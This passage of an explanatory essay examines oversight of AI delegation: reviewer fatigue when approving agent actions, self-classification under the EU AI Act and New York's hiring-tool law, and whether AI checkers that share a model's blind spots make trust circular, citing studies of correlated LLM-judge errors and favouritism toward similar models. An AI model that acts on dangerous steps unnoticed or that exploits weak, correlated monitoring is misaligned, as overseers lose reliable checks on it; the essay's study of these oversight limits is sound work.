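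Their evidence is better for short-term fatigue than for lasting harm. The fall from 17% to 5% in the August experiment is consistent with fatigue within a session. For long-term loss of skill, they rely largely on users' own accounts and on studies of other AI tools, including early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. That explains why supervising agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

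Anthropic's usage data can't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect experienced users to approve fewer actions. They differ over how well those users would catch an agent doing something dangerous. Experienced users should catch more planted errors than new users if they have learned where to look, and fewer if the work has made them less attentive. A version of the August experiment that compared new and experienced users on their own projects would help show which side is right.

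Mitchell and colleagues would also find auto mode reasonable, judging by some of the remedies they propose. They want firm limits on what an agent may do without approval, automatic checks on matters that need no human judgement, and related actions grouped so that a person can review them together. These measures all leave people with fewer and better questions. But they also want organisations to look after reviewers, with breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice at doing the work without AI. In their view, reviewers should not gain from the actions they approve, or have to meet an output target while reviewing, as the loan officer with forty seconds per file does.

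They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as the August experiment did. A lender could slip 20 files with deliberate mistakes into its officers' queue each month. If the officers caught 8 of the 10 they saw before lunch but only 3 of the 10 they saw late in the day, the lender would have a reason to hold the afternoon's doubtful files until morning. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could easily use to grade staff, so the officers should know that it happens and what the results are for. The lender could find out whether its officers or an AI checker guard its boundary better by running the same files through the checker and counting both the mistakes each let through and the sound decisions each stopped.

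## Do companies classify their own systems correctly?

Under the AI Act, providers decide whether their own systems are high-risk. Under New York City's law on hiring software, employers decide whether the law covers the tools they use. Companies can misclassify a system by mistake, because the rule is hard to apply, or deliberately, because the right category costs more. Better guidance should reduce the mistakes, but it won't stop companies from misclassifying systems deliberately.

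Someone who knew the correct classifications could look for the difference in the direction of companies' errors. Suppose 100 systems are high-risk, another 100 are exempt, and researchers check how companies classified them.

| | High-risk systems classed as exempt | Exempt systems classed as high-risk | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | 20 | 20 | 160 |
| Motivated error | 40 | 0 | 160 |

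The companies are right 80% of the time in both rows, so accuracy alone can't show which kind of error they make. Even if their errors mostly run in one direction, that doesn't prove bad faith, because a badly worded rule can mislead honest readers in the same way. The evidence of bad faith would be stronger if people with nothing to gain classified the same systems and made fewer lenient mistakes than the companies did.

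### Honest mistakes

Researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich built an online tool that turns the Act's classification rules into a decision tree, where each answer determines the next question. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) reports how 78 employees of one large international company used it. Eleven applied it to one of their own AI projects while at least two evaluators watched, and 67 used it alone.

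Only half of the observed users who answered a follow-up question felt confident using the tool to classify a system. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine people named the question about the product-safety route, which asks whether any of 20 EU laws requires a third party to assess the product. To answer it, an engineer has to know the scope and procedures of each law that might apply.

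The observed users also struggled with terms in the AI Act, including "AI system", "direct interaction with natural persons" and "safety component". The EU's machinery regulation defines a safety component differently, so an engineer who knows that definition may mistakenly apply it to the Act. The Digital Omnibus has since narrowed the Act's definition.

The study measured confidence and difficulty but did not measure accuracy. Schnitzer and colleagues give no error rate, though they saw several users misclassify systems. The 46 people who reported no difficulty may include some who were confidently wrong. Some of the mistakes probably made systems look riskier than they were. When the tool asked about prohibited practices, several users considered how somebody might misuse their system instead of what it was for. A company trying to save money would be unlikely to make that mistake deliberately.

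*Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurately people classified AI systems under the draft Act. The 16 participants worked in AI-related fields, and seven had a legal background. Each classified four systems using extracts from the draft and another four using a decision tree, choosing between prohibited, high, limited and minimal risk. Hanif and colleagues scored accuracy only on the four systems that the draft itself covered: a spam filter, a chatbot, software that recognises patients' emotions, and remote biometric identification of political protesters. For these and for four harder cases, they also measured how far participants agreed with each other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

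| | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, obvious cases | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| Agreement, obvious cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Agreement, hard cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Each condition had 32 answers, so those percentages amount to 21 correct without the tree and 23 with it, a gain small enough to be due to chance. All the agreement scores fall well below 0.67, the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. On the hard cases, people agreed less when they used the tree. One hard case was a system that detects when a truck driver is tired and plays a sound to keep them driving. Some participants thought it violated human dignity and should be banned, while others thought it would benefit drivers and their employers.

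Nearly half of the participants who used the decision tree on the emotion-recognition software classified it as limited risk, instead of high risk, because it was meant to help patients. They had nothing to gain from the lenient category, so a company that makes the same mistake isn't necessarily being dishonest. But the participants worked from a draft whose categories have since changed, and they spent less than two minutes per system on average. A provider with more time and a good lawyer should classify its systems more accurately.

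An older review suggests that the correct classification was unclear for many systems. In March 2023, the German initiative appliedAI published *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, which sorted 106 business systems using drafts of the law. It classified 19 (18%) as high-risk and 44 (42%) as low-risk, and found that one might be prohibited. The other 42 (40%) were unclear. The high-risk share could therefore have been from 18% to 58%, compared with the European Commission's estimate of 5% to 15%.

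Much of the uncertainty came from single words. The draft covered software that allocates tasks to workers, but appliedAI couldn't tell what counted as a task, or how allocating one differed from recommending it. It was also unsure whether software that predicts when a machine needs maintenance could be a safety component when it isn't part of the machine. These figures are now out of date. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges that the analysis left out the exemptions in Article 6(3), which may have settled some of the unclear cases and created others.

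A company that interprets an unclear rule leniently is not cheating or making an obvious mistake. appliedAI expected companies to choose the high-risk category instead when in doubt, to avoid risks. If so, vague rules would mainly create unnecessary paperwork. But this was a prediction by an organisation that wants European AI to be competitive and had reason to stress the burden on business. There is some evidence from New York of what companies actually do.

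### New York's silent employers

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to automated tools for hiring and promotion. Employers may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

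The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the department's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition.

Suppose an employer rates every applicant on an interview, a written test and a score from a trained model, using weights that outsiders can't see. If the model's score counts for 40% of the total, the interview 35% and the test 25%, the law applies. If the employer swaps the weights of the model's score and the interview, the law probably doesn't apply, even though the software is the same and most of the same people may get jobs.

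For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. They did this in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

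The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. The researchers list seven possible reasons for an employer's silence. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit it prefers to keep private. It may have sent candidates their notices by email or post, or put the documents where job seekers can't find them. Some of these are lawful and others aren't, but an outsider can't tell which applies. The researchers call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had visibly complied, but not those that had broken the law, because they didn't know how many employers the law covered.

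Of the 26 employers that replied to Consumer Reports' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. Its lack of a posted audit was a sign that the law had changed its behaviour, but a count of posted audits would make it look like a possible offender.

### Reasons to stay silent

Employers have a motive to stay out of Local Law 144's scope, because a published audit can be used against them. Auditors report an impact ratio, which compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, women's ratio is 35/50, or 0.7. The law sets no minimum, but American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 gives a rejected applicant's lawyer useful evidence. A discrimination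 case can cost much more than the fine for publishing nothing, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

The published audits look rather favourable, with only nine of the 386 ratios the researchers collected falling below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post it.

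This is the best evidence of motivated behaviour in New York, but it is second-hand and concerns a step after classification. Those clients had accepted that the law covered their systems and then kept the audit results private. An employer that decides at the start that its tool isn't covered has the same incentive and runs less risk, because there is no audit for anyone to find. The study doesn't show how many employers reasoned this way. Some did more than they thought the law required, including one that posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered.

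### What the city checked

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post for DCI, a consultancy that sells services connected with such audits.

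The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, in areas such as the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

These figures show weak supervision, but not how often employers wrongly decide that the law doesn't cover them. All 32 companies had already posted audits, so the comparison left out every employer that hadn't. The 17 problems were only potential violations, and one company may account for several of them.

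The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. That is weak reassurance, because it seldom looked beyond complaints, and most complaints may not have reached it. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found. The department may have become more active since then. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicted more aggressive enforcement by the department in general, citing more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine.

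### Low use or unclear rules

Defenders of self-classification can reply that few employers post audits because few use tools that the law covers. Surveys suggest that AI is common in recruitment, but no reliable figure exists for the share of employers that use it. The law also excludes many tools, including software that schedules interviews and scores that count for less than the interview does. If so, the 23 employers that said the law didn't apply to them may all have been right. Neither the student search nor the Comptroller's audit rules this out.

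Others accept that companies make mistakes but think clearer definitions would prevent most of them. The European Commission's draft guidelines take this approach. Wesley Horion, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*, calls self-assessment a deliberate choice to reduce administrative burdens, not a loophole. He describes the guidelines as a collection of examples that the Commission will keep updating. Providers can also ask a help desk questions.

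The Siemens and TU Munich study supports this approach, since users opened definitions and worked examples more often than any other form of help. Only about 9% of the 67 users who worked alone clicked for an expert's contact details, although users rated having an expert available very highly. But Hanif and colleagues' decision tree did not improve agreement on hard cases, so more guidance may mainly help with systems that were already fairly easy to classify.

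With a clearer line, a company can also see how to stay just outside it, as the employer with the adjustable weights could do. The Commission's draft prevents one way of doing this by treating components that jointly influence a decision as a single system, according to Pinsent Masons. A provider therefore couldn't split a ranking tool into a part that extracts facts, a part that scores them and a part that sorts the scores, and call each one a narrow procedural task. The AI Act's profiling rule also helps, because it applies regardless of how much weight a recruiter gives the score. Avoiding the stricter category is therefore probably harder for a provider in Europe than New York's experience suggests.

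### What each remedy would detect

The remedies differ most in whether they can find a company that has said nothing.

| Remedy | Wrong reason for a declared exemption | Company that declares nothing | Faults in the system itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Yes, if someone reads the entry | No | No |
| Spot checks of registered systems | Yes | No | Only if inspectors test the system |
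| Spot checks of silent companies | No | Yes | Only if inspectors test the system |
| Penalties | No, but they make cheating riskier | No, but they make silence riskier | No |
| Independent audit | Only if the auditor examines the classification | Only if the duty doesn't depend on the company's own judgement | Yes, with enough access |

New York has no central register of audits, which made the students' search much harder. When they couldn't find an audit report within half an hour, they had visited an average of 19 pages. A register like the EU's would fix that, but such a register contains only what companies choose to enter. New York City has the same problem with its own agencies. City & State (2026) reported in August that a state audit had criticised the city for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesman responded that the latest annual list contained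 a record number of tools, but that doesn't show how many are missing.

Spot checks could settle the argument about low use if inspectors also visited companies that have declared nothing. In the Cornell study, 373 employers had posted no audit. If inspectors examined how a random 50 of them picked staff and found ten using covered tools without an audit, that would suggest about 75 violators among the 373, plausibly between roughly 40 and 125. If they found none, the true share would probably be below 6%, and low use would be a good explanation for the missing audits. The department would need the power to demand records, and there is some disagreement about whether it can investigate proactively. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving it no such power, while the Comptroller's staff concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempts it.

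Penalties work only if someone detects the violations. If an audit costs $20,000 and the maximum fine for a year's violation is $547,500, skipping the audit is cheaper on average whenever the chance of that fine is below about 3.7%. An employer that posted nothing in 2024 had little reason to think its chance was that high. Larger fines would lower that threshold, but they would do little for someone who has misread "safety component", except perhaps make them worried enough to hire a lawyer or choose the high-risk category unnecessarily.

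An independent audit can find faults that a register wouldn't show, such as a tool that works badly for one group. In New York, however, the employer must first decide whether the law covers its tool, so a company that wrongly decides it isn't covered never gets audited. An Illinois law avoids part of this problem. From 2028, it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Outsiders can tell whether a company is a large frontier developer more easily than they can tell how heavily a recruiter weighs a score. But the law is aimed at a handful of companies and won't reach most makers of hiring or credit software.

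Auditors also need access to the algorithm, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules don't say how they get it, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret that evidence. The rules also don't say whether an audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring process. Most employers rent their software, so neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the vendor's training data. The published audits omitted about a fifth of the impact ratios because the groups were too small, which the rules allow. Many of the missing ratios were for indigenous applicants.

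To check a classification, an auditor would need the recruiters' records as well as the software. An employer's policy might give the tool's score less weight than the interview, while its recruiters open only the top-ranked applications.

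## Does using AI to choose what to delegate make trust circular?

It takes time and skill to check how a company classified its hiring tool, or which loan applications a lender's software can safely decide. A company could have a language model do this work by picking a system's legal category, listing the kinds of loan the software handles well, or approving individual decisions before they go out. Critics object that this only moves the problem, because the company must now trust the model's advice.

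1. A lender should let software settle a kind of loan only if it has good reason to think the software is reliable on such loans.
2. The lender's reason is that an AI system judged the software reliable.
3. This is a good reason only if the lender also has grounds for thinking that the judging system is reliable.
4. The lender's only grounds are the outputs of that same system, or of one that makes the same mistakes.
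5. Outputs of that sort cannot show that the system is reliable.
6. So the lender has no good reason to hand over the loans.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Philosophers have argued mostly about premises 3 and 5, which concern what counts as good grounds. Premise 4 is a factual claim about what evidence the lender has.

### The gauge that checked itself

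Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought it ridiculous to test a man's honesty by asking him whether he was honest, since an honest man and a liar would both say yes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* traces the later debate.

The American philosopher William Alston (1986) defined the problem precisely in *Epistemic Circularity*. Suppose someone tries to show that sense perception is reliable by listing many things people believed because they saw them, and finds that 97% were true. The list doesn't include the claim that perception is reliable, so the argument doesn't use its conclusion as a premise. But someone had to look again to check the beliefs, and so relied on perception. Alston called this epistemic circularity.

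Alston's verdict was fairly mild. If seeming to see a tree justifies believing there is one, without prior proof that eyesight works, then the list can justify trusting eyesight. Someone who agrees could reject premise 3. But Alston also held that such an argument can't rationally persuade anyone who really doubts the source. A loan manager who already relies on a model might find its self-reported record reassuring, but a sceptical banking supervisor would have no reason to accept any of it.

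According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston later added that a crystal-ball gazer could argue in the same way, so the argument doesn't distinguish sources that deserve trust from those that don't. Anyone deciding what to delegate to AI has to make that distinction. Lynch and Silva (2016) argue that Alston was right to remain uneasy.

In 2000 Jonathan Vogel made the worry more precise with the example of Roxanne, a driver who has never tested her petrol gauge. When it reads full, she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge and tank agree. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. The gauge does work, so her beliefs about the tank are true, but she has only ever compared the gauge with itself. Vogel called this bootstrapping. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same problem affects any theory that lets a source provide knowledge before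 anyone knows that the source is reliable. Some philosophers have tried to accept bootstrapped knowledge, but Kallestrup, in *Bootstrap and rollback*, finds their attempts unsatisfactory.

One diagnosis of Roxanne's mistake is that she would have reached the same conclusion if the gauge had been stuck. It is disputed whether knowledge always requires a method that would have given a different answer if the belief were false, because some ordinary knowledge about the future doesn't meet that condition. But the condition works well for an auditor, who can ask whether a check would have come out differently if the software were bad.

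Whether this trust is circular depends on the kind of error the AI makes. Alvin Goldman pointed out that a randomly unreliable source would produce conflicting beliefs, which people would notice. If a lender runs one application through its model five times and gets three approvals and two refusals, it can tell without any outside evidence that the model is unreliable on that application. But if the model misjudges every seasonal worker in the same way, all five runs will agree, so repeating them won't reveal the error.

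Lending software also isn't what Alston called a "basic" source, which matters for premise 4. A source is basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to draw on that source. Eyesight and the other senses, unlike the software, are probably basic, because even a camera needs someone to look at the picture. A lender can compare the software's decisions with repayments or with what an officer learns by telephone.

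### Three checks on the same 1,000 loans

Suppose the lender's software decides 1,000 loans and gets 20 (2%) wrong. An AI checker examines each decision before it goes out. For simplicity, assume the checker never stops a sound decision and officers correct every mistake it reports.

| Checker | Share of errors missed | Errors reported | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with mostly different weaknesses | 10% | 18 | 2 |
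| A model with many of the same blind spots | 60% | 8 | 12 |
| The software's own model, repeating its judgement | 100% | 0 | 20 |

A checker that shares the software's blind spots lets through 12 mistakes instead of 2. The software's true error rate is 2%, but if the lender estimates it from the checker's reports, it will get 1.8% with the dissimilar model, 0.8% with the similar one and zero when the software checks itself. Missed mistakes make the software look more accurate than it is, so the lender is likely to hand over more loans when the checker is worse.

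Only the self-check is strictly circular. A real model that reviews its own work would probably catch some of its errors. But the lender can't learn from the model alone how many it misses, so the lender is in the same position as Roxanne.

A similar model is a separate source, so its agreement with the first model is some evidence that the first is right. It is good evidence if the two models' errors don't overlap, but it weakens as the overlap grows, until the second model adds nothing to the first.

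The lender's trust is no longer circular once it tests the checker on known errors. Suppose repayment records and senior officers have shown that 200 old decisions were wrong, and the checker flags 180 of them. The lender now has a reason, independent of any model, to expect the checker to miss about 10% of similar errors. The test would be informative even if the checker were a copy of the software, because the copy would presumably do badly and the lender would find out. The choice of checker affects how many errors get through, but not whether the trust is circular.

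### How much do models' errors overlap?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models in the 71-model comparison were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. In the 349-model comparison, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more similar errors, as did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

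In one study that used models to grade other models, each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that the mistakes of 130 models grew more alike as the models became more capable, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. The correction is needed because two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they look alike without sharing any weakness. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. A large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model from Meta 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice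 version of the test, 51% against 41%.

Errors are more strongly correlated among newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better response in each of the same 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means errors coincide only by chance and 1 means they always coincide.

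If two judges have the same error rate e and an error correlation ρ, the chance that one is wrong when the other is wrong is

e + ρ(1 − e).

With e at 0.08 and ρ at 0.56, this comes to about 0.60. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.08. So the 60% miss rate in the loan example is about what these figures imply for leading models checking each other, at least on this kind of task.

Adding judges helps less than a lender might expect. Hossain and colleagues calculate how many independent judges n judges are equivalent to as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. For the three leading models, this is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. They caution that the figure measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Using judges from different companies made little difference. The errors of leading judges from different providers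 had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

A majority vote among models can even do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote often went to that option.

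Passing a first model's doubtful cases to a second also doesn't help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this with Jev, a cheap model that returns probabilities instead of text, on work such as essays and chatbot replies that people had already graded. Three language models repeated Jev's verdict on 96% of its most confident errors, which a deferral rule would never pass on. If the models' errors were independent, that figure would have been about 50%. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to one of these models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds picked in hindsight.

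These studies probably overstate the overlap somewhat. When an answer key is wrong, every model that gets the question right counts as mistaken, so the models seem to err together. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that noisy human grades could produce part of their pattern. The problem is worse for very accurate judges, because a few bad answers in the key can account for a large share of their "errors".

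A judge much stronger than the model it evaluates does help. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had judges compare two versions of an answer, one of which used a user's feedback. When a small model wrote the answers, a strong model correctly preferred the version that used feedback 80.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the small model judging itself. When a large model wrote them, the outside judge and the large model scored almost the same, 54.6% and 54.4%. A lender with modest software can therefore buy a better judge, but a company that already uses one of the best models has few better ones to choose from.

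A lender could instead use a model with different weaknesses as its checker. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open-weight models correlated at only 0.07. But the small models were right just 66% of the time, so the lender would have to sort through many false alarms.

### Sorting systems into legal categories

Classification under the AI Act is an obvious job for a language model, since the professionals in Hanif and colleagues' test found it hard.

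Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2024), in *Atlas of AI Risks*, used a language model to generate 138 uses of facial recognition and classify them by risk under the Act. Human assessors agreed with 90% of its labels. In all 14 disagreements, the model labelled the use low-risk, but the assessors thought the description contained too little information to decide.

Some of the 14 might turn out to be low-risk once someone described them fully, but the model should not have given an answer for any of them. A good deferral rule would have passed these cases to a person, whereas a company that followed the model would have treated all 14 as low-risk without further review. The 90% is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because three compliance experts from the researchers' own company labelled only 18 of the uses, and the researchers labelled the other 120 themselves.

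*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, March 2026) describes a larger test that relied less on human judgement. One model wrote 339 scenarios, and another classified them with the help of the Act's text. A scenario counted as high-risk if the researchers had asked the first model for a high-risk one. The second model recognised 88% of these, missing about 10 of 86. It recognised only 29% of the minimal-risk scenarios and apparently put most of the rest in the next category up, so its errors there were on the strict side.

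The scores measure how often one model's label matched what another model was supposed to write, which is not quite the same as legal correctness. Davvetas and colleagues say that legal experts still need to validate the scenarios. They note that the Act might prohibit one system labeled "high-risk", which manipulates social media posts to influence voters. A classifier that labeled it "prohibited" would have been marked wrong, even though that answer may be correct.

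### Two "wrong" answers that were right

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes a challenge, published in November, that gave people more control over the standard. One person prepared 110 questions about the AI Act, with up to five criteria for a correct answer to each, and a second person reviewed them. Eight AI systems answered the questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer met the criteria. Two of the eight ran on GPT-5.5, also an OpenAI model. The best systems met every criterion on about 90% of the questions.

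The systems most often failed the question of whether an AI system is high-risk if it structures information, or removes duplicates, for a use on the Annex III list. They failed next most often when asked the same about a system that detects patterns in decisions or departures from those patterns. For both questions, the criteria required a clear "no" and counted "not necessarily" as a fail. GPT-5.4 failed the answers in 45 of 48 judgements on the first question and 43 of 48 on the second.

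But "not necessarily" is the better answer to both questions, because profiling overrides any exemption and neither question ruled it out. A tool that compares individual loan officers' decisions to find unusual ones might well be evaluating their performance at work, which is a form of profiling. The exemption for detecting patterns also depends on how the tool affects human assessments, which the question didn't mention.

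The challenge's materials contained the correct rule. In half the tests, the systems first received a prepared conversation explaining that the exemption doesn't apply to profiling. Virgolin and colleagues concede that these failures may partly reflect the question writer's preference for a decisive answer.

GPT-5.4 couldn't correct the mistake because it was instructed never to question the criteria. A human reviewer checked 50 of its judgements and agreed with all of them. But a person applying the same criteria would have failed the same answers, so this agreement doesn't show that the criteria were right.

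Two questions out of 110 hardly affect the ranking, but these two concern when a system stops counting as high-risk. A company that tuned its legal assistant to score well on them would teach it to declare systems exempt too readily. Testing a model against human answers lets the lender avoid circular trust only if someone has checked those answers.

### Outcomes that the lender never sees

Repayment is better evidence than any answer key, because no model decides whether a borrower pays. But refused applicants leave no repayment record. If the software approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of those borrowers default, the lender knows that 95% of the approvals were right but has no such figure for the 300 refusals. The New York bail study had the same problem, which researchers call selective labels because the decision they want to evaluate also determines which outcomes they can observe.

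Missing outcomes can lead two models to make some of the same errors. If the software wrongly refuses loans to most seasonal workers, few of them appear in the repayment records. A checker trained on those records also learns little about seasonal workers, and may well approve the refusals.

Suppose the lender offers €500 test loans to 60 of the 300 refused applicants, chosen at random. If 24 repay, about 120 of the 300 would probably have repaid such a loan, with a plausible range of roughly 80 to 160. The 36 unpaid loans would cost the lender up to €18,000 and leave the borrowers with debts they couldn't manage. A responsible lender would therefore test only applicants just below its cut-off, but it would then learn little about the others.

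A lender could also look at how the people it refused fared with other lenders. This works only if other lenders' software makes different mistakes. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates for the job. Still, if lenders' models agree to a similar degree, many people whom one lender wrongly refuses will have no repayment record with any lender.

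Some facts are available before a loan goes out. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a model that flagged an answer as faulty once it could see the three retrieved passages the answer was based on. Likewise, a checker with access to the payslip can catch a misread salary that it could not spot from the software's summary alone.

### Rules that need no judgement

A fixed prohibition avoids the circle by making the judgement unnecessary. If the lender bars its software from approving any loan above €5,000, nobody needs to know how well the software judges larger loans. But the lender gives up the software's help with larger loans it would have handled well, and the rule produces no evidence about whether €5,000 is the right limit.

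The lender must also be able to apply the rule without a model. It can do this with a limit on loan size, because the size of each loan is recorded in the file. If the lender instead bars the software from deciding about "vulnerable customers", somebody has to work out who is vulnerable. If the lender uses a language model for that, it is again relying on a model's judgement to limit what a model may decide, and it will need to test that judgement like any other.

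### Three hundred files drawn by lot

The most general remedy is for people to review a random sample of the decisions that the software made alone. If the software's true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly drawn files contain no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 files would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if reviewers find nothing wrong in 300 files, the lender can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, because the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean files. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean files.

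The lender can use such a sample to measure how well its AI checker works, without relying on either model's assessment of itself. With the dissimilar checker from the earlier example, about 2 in 1,000 released decisions are wrong, and with the similar one about 12. A sample of 300 released decisions would contain at least one error a little under half the time with the dissimilar checker and about 97% of the time with the similar one.

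This arithmetic assumes that reviewers spot every error. If they spot 60%, then 300 files without a reported error only show that the true error rate is below about 1.7%. If they caught only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers stopped, the upper limit would be about 7%. Reviewers should therefore have enough time for each file and reach their own decision before they see the software's.

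A sample with no errors can also hide a high error rate in a small group. If 30 of the 300 files come from seasonal workers, the lender can say only that the error rate for them is probably below about 10%. It would need 300 files from seasonal workers to reach the 1% limit for them too. The lender also has to repeat the check with new files after a major software update, since the old results come from a system it no longer uses. It has to choose the files at random, since a model that picked them could leave out errors it made with high confidence.

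Trusted cases can also help a lender that combines several checkers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted cases to measure which mistakes the checkers share before choosing how to count their votes. They tried this on eight outside datasets, with 100 human-labelled examples for each. The procedure chose an ordinary majority vote every time, so it did not improve on that simple method in these tests.

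### Who chooses the test?

Someone still has to decide what counts as an error, who the reviewers are, and whether 1% is good enough. A sceptic can ask how the lender knows that these choices are sound, and then ask the same about the answer. The question is worth asking because the people who wrote the test in the November challenge got at least two answers wrong.

Ancient sceptics raised the same difficulty about knowledge in general. People need a reliable method to tell which beliefs are true, but they can't tell which methods are reliable without already knowing that some beliefs are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* quotes Roderick Chisholm, who ranked this problem among the most important and most difficult in philosophy.

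Alston replied that the demand for proof has to stop somewhere. If trusting a source always required a justified belief that the source is reliable, that belief would require another, without end. And if people may stop at some point, he asked why they may not stop at the outset. But he was writing about sources like perception, for which people have no substitute, so his argument does not excuse a lender that trusts an AI model from the start when it could draw 300 files to check it.

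Defenders of AI checks also point out that human institutions face the same regress. Doctors write the exams that license doctors, and the senior officers who settle disputed loan files learned the work from earlier officers. Neither group has answered the sceptic's objection, but both manage because they can correct one part of their practice while relying on the rest. In 1921 the philosopher Otto Neurath compared this to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, replacing one beam at a time while the others keep them afloat.

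This is a good reply to someone who demands a proof with no assumptions, but it doesn't justify relying on the same model everywhere. Loan officers who trained together share some mistakes, but they also differ, so an applicant whom one officer misjudges may do better with another. If a bank uses one model in every branch, it will repeat the model's mistakes in all of them at once.

The lender also has to keep its reviewers independent of the software. New officers who learn the job by reading the software's decisions may learn to assess seasonal workers the same way, and a review of 300 randomly chosen files could then find no errors because the reviewers no longer recognise them. To prevent this, the lender could have officers decide some files from start to finish without the software, and compare their decisions with repayments as well.
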